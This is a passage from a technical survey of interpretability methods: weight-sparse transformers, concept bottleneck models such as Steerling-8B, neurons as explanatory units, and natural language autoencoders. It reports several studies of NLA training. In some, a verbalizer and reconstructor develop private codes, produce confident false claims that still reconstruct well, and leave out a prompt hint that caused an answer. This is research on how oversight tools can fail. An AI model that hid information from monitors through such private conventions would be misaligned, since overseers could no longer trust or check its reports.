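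To test the bridges, the researchers gave both models a string that opened with a double quotation mark. They then set the sparse model's quote-type channel to the value it would have for a single mark, and used the bridge to make the corresponding change in the dense model. The dense model's probability of closing the string with a single mark rose steeply. A similar test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect.

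With bridges, the readable units belong to the sparse model rather than the dense model that the analyst wants to explain, which raises the question of faithfulness again. Gao and colleagues note that each bridge can be viewed as an SAE whose latents are the sparse model's activations. The sparse model is then a kind of replacement model, and it could reach the same predictions as the dense model by different steps. The quotation-mark test shows that one channel corresponds to a direction the dense model uses, but not that the dense model detects, copies and outputs the mark in the same way as the sparse circuit.

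### Labels for single weights

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) tried to describe when each weight matters across all of a model's training text, rather than starting from a task. They set one weight to zero and recorded where the model's predictions changed most. A language model then described those places with up to 100 short rules written as Python functions. One weight, for example, mattered almost only at the words "import" and "from".

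To score a rule, they removed the weight everywhere except where the rule applied, then removed it only where the rule applied. Suppose removing a weight everywhere raises the loss by 0.0010 nats. If keeping it only where the rule applies cuts the increase to 0.0001, the rule recovers 90 percent of the effect. If keeping it everywhere else leaves an increase of 0.0008, the other places account for 20 percent. The score is the smaller of 0.9 and 1 − 0.2, which is 0.8. To pass, a rule must score at least 0.75 and apply to no more than half of all tokens.

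Each rule also had to work on text that the language model had not seen when it wrote the rule. The strictest test required a reliably high average over ten further samples. The researchers ran the same tests on two dense models, Pythia 70M and one with the same architecture and training stories as Drori's sparse model.

| Model | Passed on original text | Passed on new text | Passed strictest test |
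|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, stories | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense, stories | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia 70M | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

Almost none of the 12 percent for Pythia survived repeated testing, though without the controls it might have looked like a modest success. Some of the difference between sparse and dense models arises because a single weight in a dense model usually has a tiny effect, which is hard to measure reliably. But the sparse models also did better when Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim compared weights with effects of similar size. About a quarter of the weights with the largest effects in the sparse models passed the strictest test.

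Changing the language model that wrote the rules moved the pass rates by up to 30 percentage points, although the order of the four models stayed the same. The rules mostly check one token or its immediate neighbors, so they would miss, for example, a weight that matters only inside an open string. They also describe when a weight matters without explaining what it does. Even in a model built to be readable, most nonzero weights lack a reliable short description.

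### Models that predict through named concepts

A concept bottleneck model starts from a list of named concepts, whereas sparse training leaves researchers to work out what the units mean. The model learns from labeled examples to predict how strongly each concept is present in the input, then computes its answer from those predictions. If the last step is a weighted sum, an analyst can calculate exactly how much each concept contributed.

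The names may still leave out some of what the concepts' values encode. Suppose a model has a concept called "sports", and training rewards it for giving high values to text about sports. It could learn to give 0.9 to text about men's sports and 1.0 to text about women's. Both values indicate sports, but later computation can use the difference to distinguish the two. Researchers call this leakage. Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, argue that ordinary training does not prevent it, because a component that predicts a concept well may also encode other things. They propose adding a penalty for any information beyond the concept.

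Leakage makes the label "sports" wrong or incomplete, but the unit is still faithful, because the model uses its value and changing that value has exactly the calculated effect on the output. Leakage therefore makes units that are built into the model harder to describe accurately, whereas an SAE's errors make its units less faithful to the model's computation.

No list of concepts covers everything a language model needs, so developers usually add an unnamed channel. According to *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, such hybrids are meant to limit the performance lost when everything must pass through the named concepts. The system in *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (2024) has an unnamed layer next to the named one and uses adversarial training to remove information about the named concepts from the unnamed layer. This makes the model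 less likely to bypass a listed concept, but the unnamed layer can still represent concepts that aren't on the list.

### An 8-billion-parameter example

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, describe Steerling-8B, a language model from the company Guide Labs with a list of more than 33,000 named concepts. Just before the output, the model splits its activation into three parts: a sum of named concepts, a sum of unnamed ones, and a residual containing whatever is left. Each possible next token's score is then:

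score = named part + unnamed part + residual part

If the three parts contribute 3.0, 1.5 and 0.5 to the score for "Paris", the total is 5.0. Removing a named concept that contributes 2.0 at this step lowers the score to exactly 3.0. The finished model has three times as many unnamed concepts as named ones and uses at most 32 named and 128 unnamed concepts on each token.

The split is always exact because the residual makes up any difference, as error nodes do in an attribution graph. But it covers only the final step. An ordinary stack of transformer layers computes the concepts' strengths, and Madsen and colleagues do not claim that people can understand those layers. Their attempts to steer the model by adding a concept's direction at earlier layers showed this limit. After the main stage of training, about a third of the concepts they tested stayed near zero however strongly they steered.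 They attributed this to the absence of such changes in training, and added short training phases to make the model respond to them.

To limit leakage, Madsen and colleagues often replaced the model's predicted concept strengths with the correct labels during training, so that later computation could not rely on extra information in the predictions. They phased this out later in training because a finished model has no correct labels to use. They mainly measured whether the model detects the right concepts and whether the named and unnamed parts overlap, which does not directly show how much extra information the named concepts carry.

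The main measure of readability, concept contribution, was 0.876 before instruction tuning. It adds the absolute sizes of the named and unnamed concepts' contributions, then divides by the total including the residual. Because it counts unnamed concepts, it does not show how much of a prediction an analyst could explain in words. Contributions that cancel each other can also inflate it. If the named part adds 5 to a score, the unnamed part subtracts 5 and the residual adds 1, the measure is 10/11, or 91 percent, even though the final score equals the residual.

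### What the concepts cost in capability

Madsen and colleagues trained small models with and without the concept module, on training budgets spanning three orders of magnitude. In models that write one token at a time, ten times more compute lowered the loss by about 13 percent without the module and 15 percent with it. They conclude that making a model readable raises its loss by a small amount that does not grow with scale.

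They acknowledge a simpler explanation for the steeper improvement. The list of concepts stays the same size as the model grows, so the module takes up about 89 percent of the parameters in a model with a 10-million-parameter backbone but only 4 percent in Steerling-8B. The module therefore handicaps small models more than large ones. This difference could hide a performance penalty that increases with scale, so the experiment is weak evidence that no such penalty exists.

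Madsen and colleagues compare Steerling-8B at full size with models from other developers. It averaged 51.6 percent on seven benchmarks, while six open models of similar size scored between 48.2 and 67.3 percent, with an average of about 58. The other models were trained with 2 to 16 times as much compute and on different data, so the comparison doesn't show whether the concept module lowered Steerling-8B's score. Testing that would require a second 8-billion-parameter model trained in the same way without the module.

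In a smaller experiment, Madsen and colleagues trained models of about 1.5 billion parameters with and without the residual. Removing it raised concept contribution to 100 percent by definition, but accuracy on HellaSwag fell from about 36 percent to 31. Guessing gives 25 percent, so the model lost nearly half of its advantage over chance. Madsen and colleagues kept the residual. The model without it could still use its unnamed concepts, so a model restricted to named concepts would probably have lost more accuracy.

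## The model's own neurons as units

An ordinary model's neurons are also faithful by construction, and using them as units requires no dictionary and sacrifices no capability. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Anthropic (2023) called the neuron the network's most natural unit of computation, but not a natural one for people to understand. If most neurons have good short labels, describability and faithfulness need not conflict in this part of the model. Several groups argued for this in 2025 and 2026.

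An explanation that uses the model's real neurons can still be inexact. A large model has hundreds of thousands of neurons, so an analyst approximates by keeping only some of them and reading labels instead of exact activity. In the toy model that chose between "Rome" and "Paris", neuron A fired at strength 1 and neuron C at strength 2. An analyst who keeps only the most active neuron keeps C, which adds (1, 0) to the stream, and drops A, which adds (0, 3). The stream becomes (3, 1) instead of (3, 4), and the result changes from Paris to Rome. If the analyst keeps both neurons but guesses from A's label that its strength is 0.3, the stream is (3, 1.9), and the result is still Rome.

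### Circuits made of neurons

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an explanation takes more neurons than SAE latents. The researchers used four sets of sentences in which Llama 3.1 8B has to match a verb to its subject. After "The parents", for example, the verb should be "are", not "is". Harder sentences put other words between the subject and the verb, as in "The secretaries near the cars", which should be followed by "have". For each set, the researchers chose a circuit using 300 pairs of sentences, each pair with one singular and one plural subject, then tested it on 40 other pairs.

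They measured m, the model's score for the right verb form minus its score for the wrong one, while replacing some units' activity with its average:

faithfulness = (m with only the circuit active − m with nothing active) / (m of the original model − m with nothing active)

completeness = (m with everything except the circuit active − m with nothing active) / (m of the original model − m with nothing active)

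A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1. Despite the name, its completeness is 0, because removing the circuit should remove the whole effect. Suppose m is 4.0 in the original model and 1.0 when every neuron is set to its average. If m is 3.7 with only the circuit active and 1.3 with everything else active, faithfulness is (3.7 − 1.0)/(4.0 − 1.0) = 0.9, and completeness is (1.3 − 1.0)/(4.0 − 1.0) = 0.1.

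About 200 of the model's roughly 459,000 neurons were enough for nearly perfect scores on both measures. Circuits of SAE latents were no sparser, even though they could include the SAE's reconstruction error as a unit.

Earlier comparisons had favored SAEs over neurons, and Arora and colleagues trace this to two choices. The first was to treat the coordinates of an MLP's output vector as its neurons. Those coordinates have no special status in the architecture, and circuits built from them were about 100 times larger than circuits built from the neurons themselves. The second was the method for estimating how much each unit matters. The usual method, integrated gradients, moves a unit in small steps between its values on the two sentences and averages the effect on m. The researchers instead froze the model's nonlinear parts at their values on the sentence, much as a local replacement model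 does, so the estimate took a single calculation. This closed the remaining gap between neurons and SAEs. They used the frozen version only to choose neurons and ran the final tests on the original model.

The circuits are small partly because the task is narrow. Averaging a neuron's activity over similar sentences preserves what they have in common, such as the fact that a verb comes next. Attention keeps running as usual, and m compares only two forms of one verb. So 200 neurons can account for the choice between "is" and "are", but they aren't enough to produce the whole sentence. The connections between neurons are harder to follow. Starting from the 1,000 most important neurons, the researchers needed about 100,000 connections to reach a faithfulness above 80 percent.

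Still, the result is good evidence that an analyst doesn't have to force a computation into new units to get a sparse account of it, since the model's own parts were sparse enough on these tasks. The verb experiments did not test labels, but a second experiment shows what role they play.

Llama 3.1 8B Instruct answered questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" Automatic tracing found 257 important neurons. The researchers picked 23 with especially meaningful labels and sorted them into six groups, including "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". They then multiplied each group's activity by a number between −4 and 4. For five of the six groups, this changed the model's top answer in ways that matched the group's label. When they suppressed the "Texas" group, for instance, the model named the capitals of other states. Changing just one neuron in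 the "say a capital" group switched the answer from the capital to the state on most of 50 such questions.

These interventions support the labels of the neurons they changed. But the readable account covers fewer than a tenth of the important neurons, which the researchers chose partly for being readable, and it leaves out 234 others that also affect the answer. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily, and they want better ways to group neurons. *Decomposing MLP Activations into Interpretable Features* (2025) describes a method that looks for small sets of neurons that fire together. In tests on Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and GPT-2, these sets steered the models better than SAE latents did. But an algorithm has to learn the sets from data, so the method loses part of the advantage of using units the model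 already has.

### Why one neuron responds to different things

In an informal essay from October 2026, Cammarata goes further and proposes, as a working hypothesis, that a network's own neurons are readable building blocks throughout. The essay's main estimate counts each neuron's positive and negative activity separately, as two "poles". The toy model's neurons could not have negative activity, but in models such as Llama and Qwen a neuron's activity is the product of two numbers. The first, the gate, is close to zero unless its total input is positive, while the second can have either sign. If the gate is 3.9 and the second number is −2, the activity is −7.8 and the neuron adds its output vector in reverse, so the two poles can do different jobs.

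Cammarata estimates from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B that about 90 percent of poles have one main function, often with small related offshoots. About 7 percent have two related functions, and 2 to 4 percent are not yet understood. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata started used GPT-4 to label neurons and found only about 1.7 percent of them interpretable by its most generous measure. Cammarata attributes the difference to better tools and newer models.

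The 90 percent figure depends on how weak an activation an analyst will count, and on what counts as one job. One neuron responds strongly to the *Titanic* and weakly to voyages in general, steam engines and other technology of the period. It seems to respond to a single ship unless the analyst counts the weak activations, which add a family of related subjects. Cammarata therefore treats the figure as a rough indication, and cares more about why different things come to share a neuron.

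Under the superposition hypothesis, features may share a neuron only because they rarely interfere with each other, so an analyst who knows one can infer little about the others. Cammarata thinks most apparent mixtures come from neurons extending their range step by step during training. One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", grew to detect "diy", and then responded to "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Each step makes sense, but someone who saw only the finished neuron might call it polysemantic.

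The most direct evidence comes from Inception v1, the image model with the neuron for cat faces and car fronts. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata retrained the model with later improvements to the architecture, keeping its size and training data the same, and found 99 to 100 percent of last-layer neurons easy to interpret. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were also easy to interpret. Smaller versions had broader neurons, such as one for cars in general, while larger versions had neurons for particular kinds of car. If a shortage of neurons caused unrelated things to share one, the smallest versions should have shown this most clearly.

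This is a good argument about Inception v1, but an image classifier has far less to represent than a language model. The evidence from language models depends more on an analyst's judgment of what belongs together. A neuron may fairly be described as having "one main job with offshoots" even though its short label omits the offshoots. *NeuronScope* (2026) instead treats many such neurons as responding to several unrelated patterns. It criticizes labeling methods that give each neuron a single description, because those descriptions are vague and miss specific patterns.

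Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, also gives theoretical reasons to doubt superposition in neurons. Linsefors argues that superposition everywhere would create too much interference, and that the work of correcting the errors would probably outweigh the benefit. Linsefors does expect something like superposition in the residual stream, where compression is much more necessary. Linsefors also notes that the weight decomposition by Bushnaq and colleagues found fewer working pieces in the MLPs than there were neurons. If Linsefors is right, describable units could distort the computation in the residual stream but not in the MLPs.

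### Removing the weak activations

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the companion paper to Cammarata's essay, quantifies some of these ideas in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer of such a model has many small MLPs, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. In Qwen3.6, the experts chosen for a token have 4,096 neurons in total at each layer. The researchers kept the 320 with the strongest activity and set the other 92.2 percent to zero, which raised the model's loss by 2.9 percent.

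The 2.9 percent increase is measured against the loss of the untouched model, a much stricter baseline than the loss of a model ruined by zero ablation. Even so, the increase may not be small. It would raise a loss of 2.0 nats to 2.058. On the invented training curve used earlier to convert loss into compute, a model trained with a third of the compute would reach the same loss. For Qwen3.6, the equivalent reduction in compute could be smaller or larger.

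The result weakens the premise that the model uses what a description leaves out, since most of these activations could be removed with only a modest effect on average. The model may still depend on the weak activations for rare inputs. Choosing which neurons to remove by how strongly they activate is also fairly crude, because a weakly active neuron can have a large output vector, as neuron A did in the toy model.

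Tigges and colleagues studied what the neurons do by tracing which earlier neurons drive each one and which later neurons use its output. They grouped these patterns into "modes". Two uses of a neuron belong to the same mode if they play the same part in the computation, even if the texts look different. Most neurons had a single mode, or one that mattered far more than the rest. AI agents then experimented on the neurons and wrote labels for them, and the researchers tested the labels in several ways.

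The first was a detection test, in which a judge was right 95 percent of the time when the alternative was random text. The labels clearly carry information, but random text is an easy alternative. If a neuron fires on Colorado and not on Utah, the label "western American states" would still score well, because few random passages mention Utah. Testing the label on passages about Utah would expose the mistake. The test would also barely penalize a label that left out rare cases, such as the tornadoes that one Colorado neuron occasionally fires on.

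The second test replaced a neuron's activity with activity predicted from its label. The researchers first removed the neuron and measured the damage to the model's predictions. A judge then read the label and predicted the neuron's activity on each token, and the researchers measured how much of the damage these predicted values repaired. In the range of strong activity, they repaired 73 percent of the damage that could be repaired.

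The 73 percent is a share of the most that any prediction in the test could recover, which can be less than the total damage. In an invented case, removing a neuron raises the loss by 0.010, and the best possible prediction could recover 0.006 of that. Recovering 73 percent of 0.006 repairs about 0.0044, or 44 percent of all the damage. Neurons are also easiest to describe when they are strongly active. Tigges and colleagues place the important range above the 97th percentile of a neuron's activity and below the 3rd, so a neuron is outside it most of the time.

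Even so, this test is more demanding than detection, because it measures how the judge's mistakes affect the model. The results were much better than in EleutherAI's attempt to replace a whole SAE encoder with labels, but the task was easier, since the judge simulated one neuron while the others kept their true values. Nobody has shown that a model can run with all its neurons simulated from labels.

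A third test used the descriptions to write new text, some of which made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. That would be hard to do with a label that merely sounded plausible, but the test covers only what activates a neuron most, not everything it responds to.

Across their experiments, Tigges and colleagues found that the more strongly a neuron fires, the more the model depends on it and the more precisely they can describe it. If that holds generally, the parts of the computation that are easiest to describe also matter most, which is nearly the opposite of a trade-off between ease of description and faithfulness. The researchers accept, however, that some neurons are polysemantic.

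### What a neuron adds to the output

Most of the evidence against neurons as units concerned what makes them fire. Shone and Dunlap looked at what neurons contribute. One neuron in layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct fires both when the model is recalling the name of a password-cracking tool, John the Ripper, and when it is recalling who wrote the fourth Gospel. The two prompts seem to have little in common, but the neuron adds "John" in both cases. An automatic label based on when the neuron fires does not mention the name.

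This neuron adds "John" when its activity is negative. Its gate is open only then, so the model always uses the reverse of its output vector. An analyst who read the output vector without checking the sign would get the effect backward.

Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or fewer of the cases they sampled. If a neuron fired on both cats and cars, and its output vector promoted both, every text about cats would receive some unwanted evidence of cars, which later layers would have to cancel or tolerate. The finding suggests that this kind of mixing is rare. The "John" neuron shows why that doesn't mean 99 percent of neurons have only one trigger.

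The "John" neuron, like the latent for words about reputation, is easier to label by its effect than by its trigger. This suggests that a unit can have a short label without being simple. To predict when the neuron will fire, an analyst still needs to know about hacking tools and Gospels, and perhaps about other uses of the name.

When the researchers moved neurons' outputs to different layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model. A label for what a neuron adds therefore need not change much from layer to layer. The researchers also tried to make the model get facts wrong by changing neurons. This usually took many neurons, which generally represented concepts related to the fact. The explanation of a single fact can therefore be long, even though its parts are generally readable. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap,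 2026) goes on to try neurons in safety work.

### How many neurons are enough

The argument for a trade-off also assumed that a reader can follow only a few units at a time. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, by the pseudonymous group inneratom-ai (2026), challenges the new work on this point. The group took the 2.9 percent rise in loss as a fixed limit and measured how many neurons each of 23 open models had to keep on a token to stay within it. The models had between 270 million and 35 billion parameters. Six were mixtures of experts, and the other 17 were dense, meaning every token passes through the whole of each MLP.

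In all four dense families, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3 the share fell from 37.9 percent in the smallest model to 21.5 percent in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed rose about twentyfold.

| Family | Sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
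| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

In the largest Gemma 3, which has 62 layers, 286,000 neurons would be about 4,600 per layer. SAEs with 100 active latents at each layer would leave an analyst only 6,200 latents to read in total, but they are less faithful than the neurons, and a model running on them would probably lose far more than 2.9 percent.

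These numbers are compatible with the circuits of 200 neurons because they measure something different. Arora and colleagues looked for the neurons that determine the choice between two verb forms, with the rest set to their average values. inneratom-ai looked for the neurons required to predict ordinary text nearly as well as before, with the rest set to zero. An analyst with a specific question can work with the 200 neurons, but someone who wants to describe everything the model is doing on a token has to deal with inneratom-ai's count. The premise about a reader's limits still applies to that task, however good each label is.

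inneratom-ai also disputes the 7.8 percent of neurons that Tigges and colleagues kept. Besides the experts that the router chooses, Qwen3.6 has a shared expert that processes every token, and the original test left it untouched. Counting its neurons raises the share to about 18 percent. That fits a shared expert with 512 neurons per layer, since (320 + 512) / (4,096 + 512) is 18 percent. When the group ranked the shared and chosen experts' neurons together, the model needed 12 percent to stay within the same loss budget. It is still a sparse model by that measure, but less so than the original figure suggests.

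The neurons' apparent selectivity may have a similar problem. A neuron that receives only text about cooking will look like a cooking neuron, even if it would have fired on much else. In two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai found that neurons seemed unusually selective only on the tokens that the router sent them. Sorting the same tokens with an ordinary clustering method made the neurons look almost as selective, so much of that selectivity came from the sorting. The group has not run this check on Qwen3.6, where the choice of expert depends much less on which token it is, so the objection may not apply there. The study also doesn't test labels, so it doesn't confirm or refute Cammarata's 90 percent claim, which the group plans to study separately.

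### Labels on unfamiliar text

testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, raises a different doubt, about which texts the labels have to explain. Researchers want to look inside models largely because models can do unexpected things in unfamiliar situations. Labels that work on ordinary documents may not help there. The post suggests trying prompts with a new pattern that the model must learn on the spot, such as observations from a randomly generated process. Other candidates are gibberish, jailbreaks, system prompts and "glitch tokens", rare tokens that can make a model behave erratically.

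It also proposes that an explanation should predict the model's behavior better than reading the prompt does. The Dallas example would have trouble meeting this standard, because anyone who reads the question can guess that Texas will come into the answer, and labels such as "Texas" and "say a capital" would not surprise many readers. The interventions still add something, because they show that the model passes through the intermediate step and does not simply associate Dallas with Austin. On a jailbreak, where the reader does not know what the model will do, the labels would be more informative, but there would be less evidence to support them.

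This doubt concerns the last two premises, that the model uses what the units omit and that an audit therefore misses behavior. An average loss over ordinary text can hide both problems. Neurons do have one advantage over a dictionary on prompts like the scrambled request for malware. The cross-layer graph for that prompt consisted largely of error nodes, whereas an analyst working with neurons would still have the model's real activity. The neurons' labels might be wrong or useless for such text, but the analyst could trace what the neurons did and test new descriptions on them.

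## Free-text descriptions trained to reconstruct activations

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) uses a description as its code, whereas researchers label an SAE's latents only after training it. One language model describes an activation in English, and another reconstructs the activation from the description alone. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presented NLAs for three of Anthropic's Claude models, and the company also uses them when it audits new models. An NLA has no fixed list of latents, and its descriptions can run to several hundred tokens, so they can express combinations of properties that no dictionary has an entry for.

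### From an activation to text and back

Both language models start as copies of the model under study. The first, the verbalizer, receives a fixed prompt to describe a vector, with the activation replacing one token's vector. It writes four or five short passages. The second, the reconstructor, has only the layers up to the one the activation came from. It reads the description, and a learned linear map turns its activation at the last token into a reconstruction of the original activation. The researchers scale all activations to length 1 beforehand.

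The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression on the squared error, while the verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning because its choice of words is discrete, like the number of active latents in an SAE. In the open-model versions, the verbalizer writes several descriptions of the same activation, and training makes the ones that led to smaller errors more likely. For example, if the activation is (0.6, 0.8), a description that leads the reconstructor to (0.8, 0.6) gives a squared error of 0.08, and one that leads it to (1, 0) gives an error of 0.80, so training favors the first. This stage of training doesn't compare either description with the text the model was reading.

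### What keeps the text readable

Gibberish would score as well as readable English on squared error if the reconstructor could decode it. In some early runs, the text became garbled while the variance explained went up. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use two safeguards to prevent this.

The first is a warm start, in which Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and listed the four or five features a language model would most likely use to predict what came next. The researchers trained the verbalizer to produce these summaries from the matching activations, and the reconstructor to predict the activations from the summaries. Claude saw only the text, so the summaries are guesses about what a model might represent. The researchers acknowledge this introduces unknown biases.

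The second is a penalty for drifting away from that starting point. Leaving aside a logarithm that the researchers apply to the error, the reward is:

reward = −‖x − x̂‖² − β × KL

Here KL measures how far the verbalizer's next-token probabilities have moved from those it had after the warm start, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty preserves the style of the summaries but does little for their accuracy, since a wrong name is as fluent as the right one. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) emphasizes that the descriptions stay readable because of the warm start and the penalty, not the reconstruction objective.

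After the warm start, NLAs typically explained 0.3 to 0.4 of the variance in the activations. Reinforcement learning raised this to 0.6 to 0.8 for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6. Paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their bullet points or translating them into French lowered the variance explained only slightly, so the information seems to be mostly in the ordinary meaning of the words rather than in a hidden code.

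### Why a false description can reconstruct well

Suppose an activation has two numbers. The first is 1 for a man's first name and −1 for a woman's. The second is 0.3 for "Mike", −0.3 for "James" and 0 for every woman's name. Men's and women's names are equally common, and so are "Mike" and "James". The text mentions "Mike", so the activation is (1, 0.3).

- The description "a person's name" is true, but the best reconstruction from it is the average over all names, (0, 0), with a squared error of 1.09.
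- The description "a man's name" is also true. The best reconstruction is (1, 0), with an error of 0.09.
- Suppose the verbalizer can't distinguish Mike from James and writes one of the two at random. The reconstructor learns that either name means only "some man's name" and returns (1, 0), so "James" also has an error of 0.09.

The false description scores as well as the best true one, with fewer words, and much better than the vague true one. Training therefore rewards the verbalizer for being specific without penalizing it for a wrong guess.

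The verbalizer could swap "man" and "woman" in every description, and the reconstructor could swap them back. The reconstruction error would not change, but the descriptions would mislead readers every time. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders through the Lens of Emergent Communication*, proves this for any consistent relabeling of the descriptions. No reconstruction score can therefore guarantee that the descriptions are true as a reader would understand them. The warm start makes a wholesale swap unlikely, but it doesn't rule out smaller errors, such as a wrong name.

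A forum post, *Fixing rewards for NLA to reduce confabulation*, describes an NLA for Qwen3.6-27B in which about 90 percent of the specific claims, such as names, numbers and quotations, had no support in the text. The variance explained was about 0.41. Replacing the specific details with others of the same kind lowered it by 0.219, while rewriting the topics and styles but keeping the details lowered it by 0.072. The reconstructor therefore got much of its information from details that were mostly unsupported.

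*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) seems to find the opposite. In a released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B, replacing a specific claim with a false one noticeably affected the reconstruction for only about 2 percent of 1,517 claims. But Dingeto changed one claim at a time, so the rest of the description could often make up for the change, whereas the forum post's test changed all the names and numbers together. Dingeto also regards the 2 percent as a lower bound, because in a control the method recovered a topic known to be in the activation only 28 percent of the time.

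Dingeto found a more serious problem using artificial data with known contents. In all five standard training runs, the verbalizer and reconstructor developed private codes, which are false wording that the reconstruction depended on. A separately trained reconstructor mostly ignored this wording but still relied on the true claims. Denamganaï looked for private conventions in two released NLAs and found signs of them in the one for Gemma 3 12B but not in the one for Qwen2.5-7B.

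### How many of the claims are true

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had a language model pick out the claims in the Opus 4.6 descriptions that it could check against the text, and sort them by specificity. For a passage about Korean history, a claim about theme might be that the text concerns records of the Joseon dynasty. A claim about an entity might name a king, and one about a detail might give a quotation. The text supported 64 percent of claims about themes, 28 percent of those about entities and 24 percent of those about details.

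Most of the false claims were at least related to the text. For example, one description of the Korean passage named a historical source that the passage didn't mention. Claims that recurred in the descriptions of neighboring tokens were more likely to be true. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a less technical account of the work, therefore recommends reading the descriptions for their themes and confirming findings with other methods.

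The released NLAs for open models do worse. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, tested four of them and found that the text contradicted or failed to support 76 to 93 percent of their claims. In one example, the text gave a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell. The description correctly conveyed that the text was giving someone's real name, but it included three wrong names, two of which ended in "ell" like the real one.

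Descriptions like this can still be informative. A judge given only the description picked the text's true continuation out of ten candidates 97 to 99 percent of the time. Lek and colleagues also count a claim as unsupported if the text doesn't state or imply it, even if the model represents it. In one of Anthropic's cases, the descriptions suggested that Opus 4.6 took an English-speaking user for a Russian speaker. This wasn't in the prompt, but the model went on to answer in Russian. Checking claims against the text therefore doesn't directly measure how well they describe the model.

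Denamganaï tested whether a reader could use the descriptions to distinguish a true account of a conversation from false ones. A score of 0 means the reader did no better than with descriptions shuffled among conversations, and 100 percent means it ranked the accounts perfectly. If shuffled descriptions give 0.40 and the real ones give 0.70, the score is 0.30/0.60, or 50 percent. For Qwen2.5-7B, automated readers scored 58 to 74 percent at identifying which conversation an account was about. When the false accounts were fluent and differed from the true one in only one or two claims, a language model scored 12 percent for Qwen and about 25 percent for Gemma. The same model scored 92 to 100 percent when it read the conversation itself instead of the descriptions.

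These accounts concerned facts in the conversation, which an analyst could look up anyway. Denamganaï also tested for something the conversation didn't reveal, namely whether a hint in the prompt had caused the model's answer. A linear probe could detect this from the activation, but the NLA descriptions never mentioned the hint. So at least some of the failure came from the descriptions, not from information missing in the activation.

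### Editing a planned rhyme

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether a description could identify something Opus 4.6 uses. They gave the model the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The description of the activation at the end of this line repeatedly mentioned a rabbit, which suggested that the model had already planned its rhyme. The description also contained invented material, including a phrase about wearing a white jacket.

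The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" throughout the description. They ran both versions through the reconstructor, subtracted the original result from the edited one, and added a scaled copy of the difference to the model's activation. When the scaling was large enough, the model stopped ending the couplet with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became its most common rhymes. The edit worked only about half the time, and some of the other endings were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

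This is reasonable evidence that the activation influences the rhyme and that the reconstructor can translate words into directions that affect the model's output. It doesn't support the rest of the description. The invented jacket appeared in both versions, so its contribution would largely have canceled in the subtraction. The edit might also have worked just by making the word "mouse" more likely, whether or not the model had a plan.

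Partly for this reason, the researchers ran a second experiment in which they asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number, but the prompt indicated that even numbers earned a reward. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description made the model more likely to give odd numbers. Šekrst and Geld argue that this result also has a weaker explanation. Adding the vector puts the edited content into the model, which may then simply follow it like a fresh instruction. If so, the result would not establish that the original activation encoded a belief about rewards.

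A stricter test entirely replaced the activation at the end of the line with the reconstruction from the edited description. This had no effect on Opus 4.6, but it reliably made Haiku 3.5 produce "mouse", with an NLA trained at the layer where earlier work had located the plan.

### Starting from false descriptions

Both Denamganaï and Lek et al. cite an experiment on how much an NLA depends on its starting summaries. The experimenters used Anthropic's training code on Qwen2.5-7B, with 20,000 documents instead of 100,000. They changed only what Claude wrote for the warm start.

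In one version, every summary ended with a sentence calling for the destruction of Carthage. The verbalizer learned to repeat it, but reinforcement learning removed it within 100 steps, about an eighth of the run. Descriptions had a length limit, and a sentence that is the same for every activation uses up space without improving the reconstruction. When the experimenters had Claude work a love of Carthage into its summaries, that also disappeared almost completely. Reconstruction training can therefore remove biases that carry no information.

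In another version, Claude wrote summaries that were related to the text but false, though they usually quoted the last word correctly. Another copy of Claude later judged the claims in the NLA's descriptions of 1,000 new texts. The experimenters called a claim plausible if it was true of the text, because they could not check what the model was computing.

| Starting summaries | Final variance explained | Plausible claims after warm start | Plausible claims at the end |
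|---|---|---|---|
| Normal (control) | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| False | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

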